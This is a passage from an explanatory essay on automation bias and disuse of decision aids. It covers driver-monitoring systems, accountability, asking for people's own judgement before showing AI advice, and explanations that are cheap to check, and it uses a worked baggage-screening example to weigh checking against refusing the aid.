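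Cars can also check the driver. A sensor in the steering wheel detects whether the driver is applying force, while a camera aimed at the face can measure where the eyes point. The camera is a better measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. But it can't detect whether the driver has taken in what is ahead. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students looked at every reading they needed, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis.

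Nordhoff's interviewees said that the car switched the automation off when it classified them as not supervising it properly. A driver who values the automation then has a reason to keep watching the road. This remedy acts on both decisions because it enforces monitoring by taking the automation away. It also requires a warning first, since otherwise the car would hand control to someone it had just classified as inattentive.

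Some interviewees said that the automation had disengaged although they were supervising it, and others that they had accidentally disengaged it by pressing the wheel with the wrong amount of force. Nordhoff's software found 19 mentions of the automation disengaging because of driver complacency, six of it disengaging despite supervision, and ten of drivers using the wrong force. The software counted matching phrases in the transcripts, not drivers or incidents, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these figures. But when a car wrongly registers attentive drivers as inattentive, it is giving false alarms, and some of those drivers may respond as operators do to other false alarms, by leaving the system off or finding a way to fool it.

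### Holding people responsible

Experiments have had mixed results on whether accountability makes people more careful. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel more accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students doing a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable.

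Professional pilots may already feel accountable before an experiment begins, which would leave less room for improvement. Students in a laboratory have little at stake until an experimenter tells them they will have to answer for their results.

It is also unclear which decision the students changed. They may have checked the aid's answers more carefully, or they may have ignored the aid, which was right only 60 percent of the time, and identified the targets alone. Either change would reduce total errors. With an aid that is better than its user, more careful checking would still help, but ignoring the aid would do harm. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people under pressure to do the task themselves, so an employer who punishes mistakes might end up with staff who don't use a good aid.

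### Judging first, then seeing the advice

An operator who commits to an answer before seeing the aid's answer cannot simply copy it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI system's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, which is a problem wherever they can choose not to use the system.

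They would have a point about the effort, because a screener who has to judge each bag before starting the scan cannot study the image while the scan runs. By the earlier baggage calculation, a careful screener working this way would score only 6 percent more with the 85 percent detector than with no detector, and would score higher with the 65 percent detector turned off. A rule that protects people's judgement can therefore remove most of the aid's benefit. Such a rule makes more sense for a few difficult or dangerous cases, or where the aid's advice adds no delay.

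### Making advice cheap to check

Explanations of an aid's advice should help most when checking the explanation takes less work than solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in maze experiments published in 2023. When a maze was hard to solve but the highlighted route was easy to follow, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. If an explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, accepting the answer without checking it is still the easiest option.

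Gegoff and colleagues tested this kind of convenient explanation in their experiment with uncrewed vehicles. People took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision when the screen showed all of the aid's working, and 18 seconds when it showed less. They also rated their workload slightly lower with the fuller screen.

The fuller screen also eliminated disuse of the 65 percent aid's good advice. But participants counted as using good advice only if they accepted the right vehicle and also said correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the disuse the researchers counted may therefore have come from participants who took the advice but misjudged the information.

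The fuller screen did little to help people whose aid was usually right. They rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67 percent for people with the less detailed screen. People who used the fuller screen with the poorer aid rejected 76 percent of its wrong recommendations. Everyone also learned after each mission whether the aid had been right, yet people with the better aid and the fuller screen still missed about a third of its rare mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues thought people had probably looked at the explanation less carefully when they expected it to be correct. To test this, they recommended tracking eye movements or hiding the information until someone asks for it.

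### When a better aid gets less checking

Improving the aid is the most direct remedy for disuse. People tend to check a better aid less, but this doesn't usually cancel the benefit. Gegoff and colleagues' task illustrates this if we assume, for simplicity, that the aid recommended the wrong vehicle whenever it was unreliable. In 100 missions, the 65 percent aid would give 35 wrong recommendations, and people with the fuller screen would accept about 8 of them. The 90 percent aid would give 10, and they would accept between 3 and 4. They would accept a larger share of the better aid's errors, but far fewer errors overall. Checking would have to decline much more than this before the better aid left people worse off.

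Warnings carry the opposite risk. Take a screener who uses the 85 percent detector and accepts everything it says, scoring 33.25 points a bag. A course on automation bias turns them into the careful checker, who scores 37.8. But the course also makes them uneasy, so on a share $y$ of the bags they leave the detector off and score 23.75. The course does more good than harm only if

$$37.8(1-y) + 23.75y > 33.25, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y < 0.32.$$

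If the screener stops using the detector for more than about a third of the bags, the course has made things worse, even though every bag screened with the detector now gets a proper check. The course doesn't carry this risk with the 65 percent detector, because accepting all of that detector's output scores only 14.25, and both checking the output and leaving the detector off score higher.

To estimate $y$, an experimenter has to let people refuse the aid after the training and measure how they check it when it is on. Bahner, Skitka, Gegoff and their colleagues kept the aid on for everyone who had one, and Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy decided when it was on, so their experiments can show that a remedy improved checking or the handling of advice, but not whether it made people less willing to use the aid. Drzakowski came closer but had to measure the two decisions in separate groups. A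 stronger version of her design would randomly assign people to a remedy, leave the detector optional on most bags and switch it on automatically for the rest. People's choices on the first set of bags would show whether the remedy had made them less willing to use the detector, and the second set would include enough detector errors to measure how well the same people checked it.
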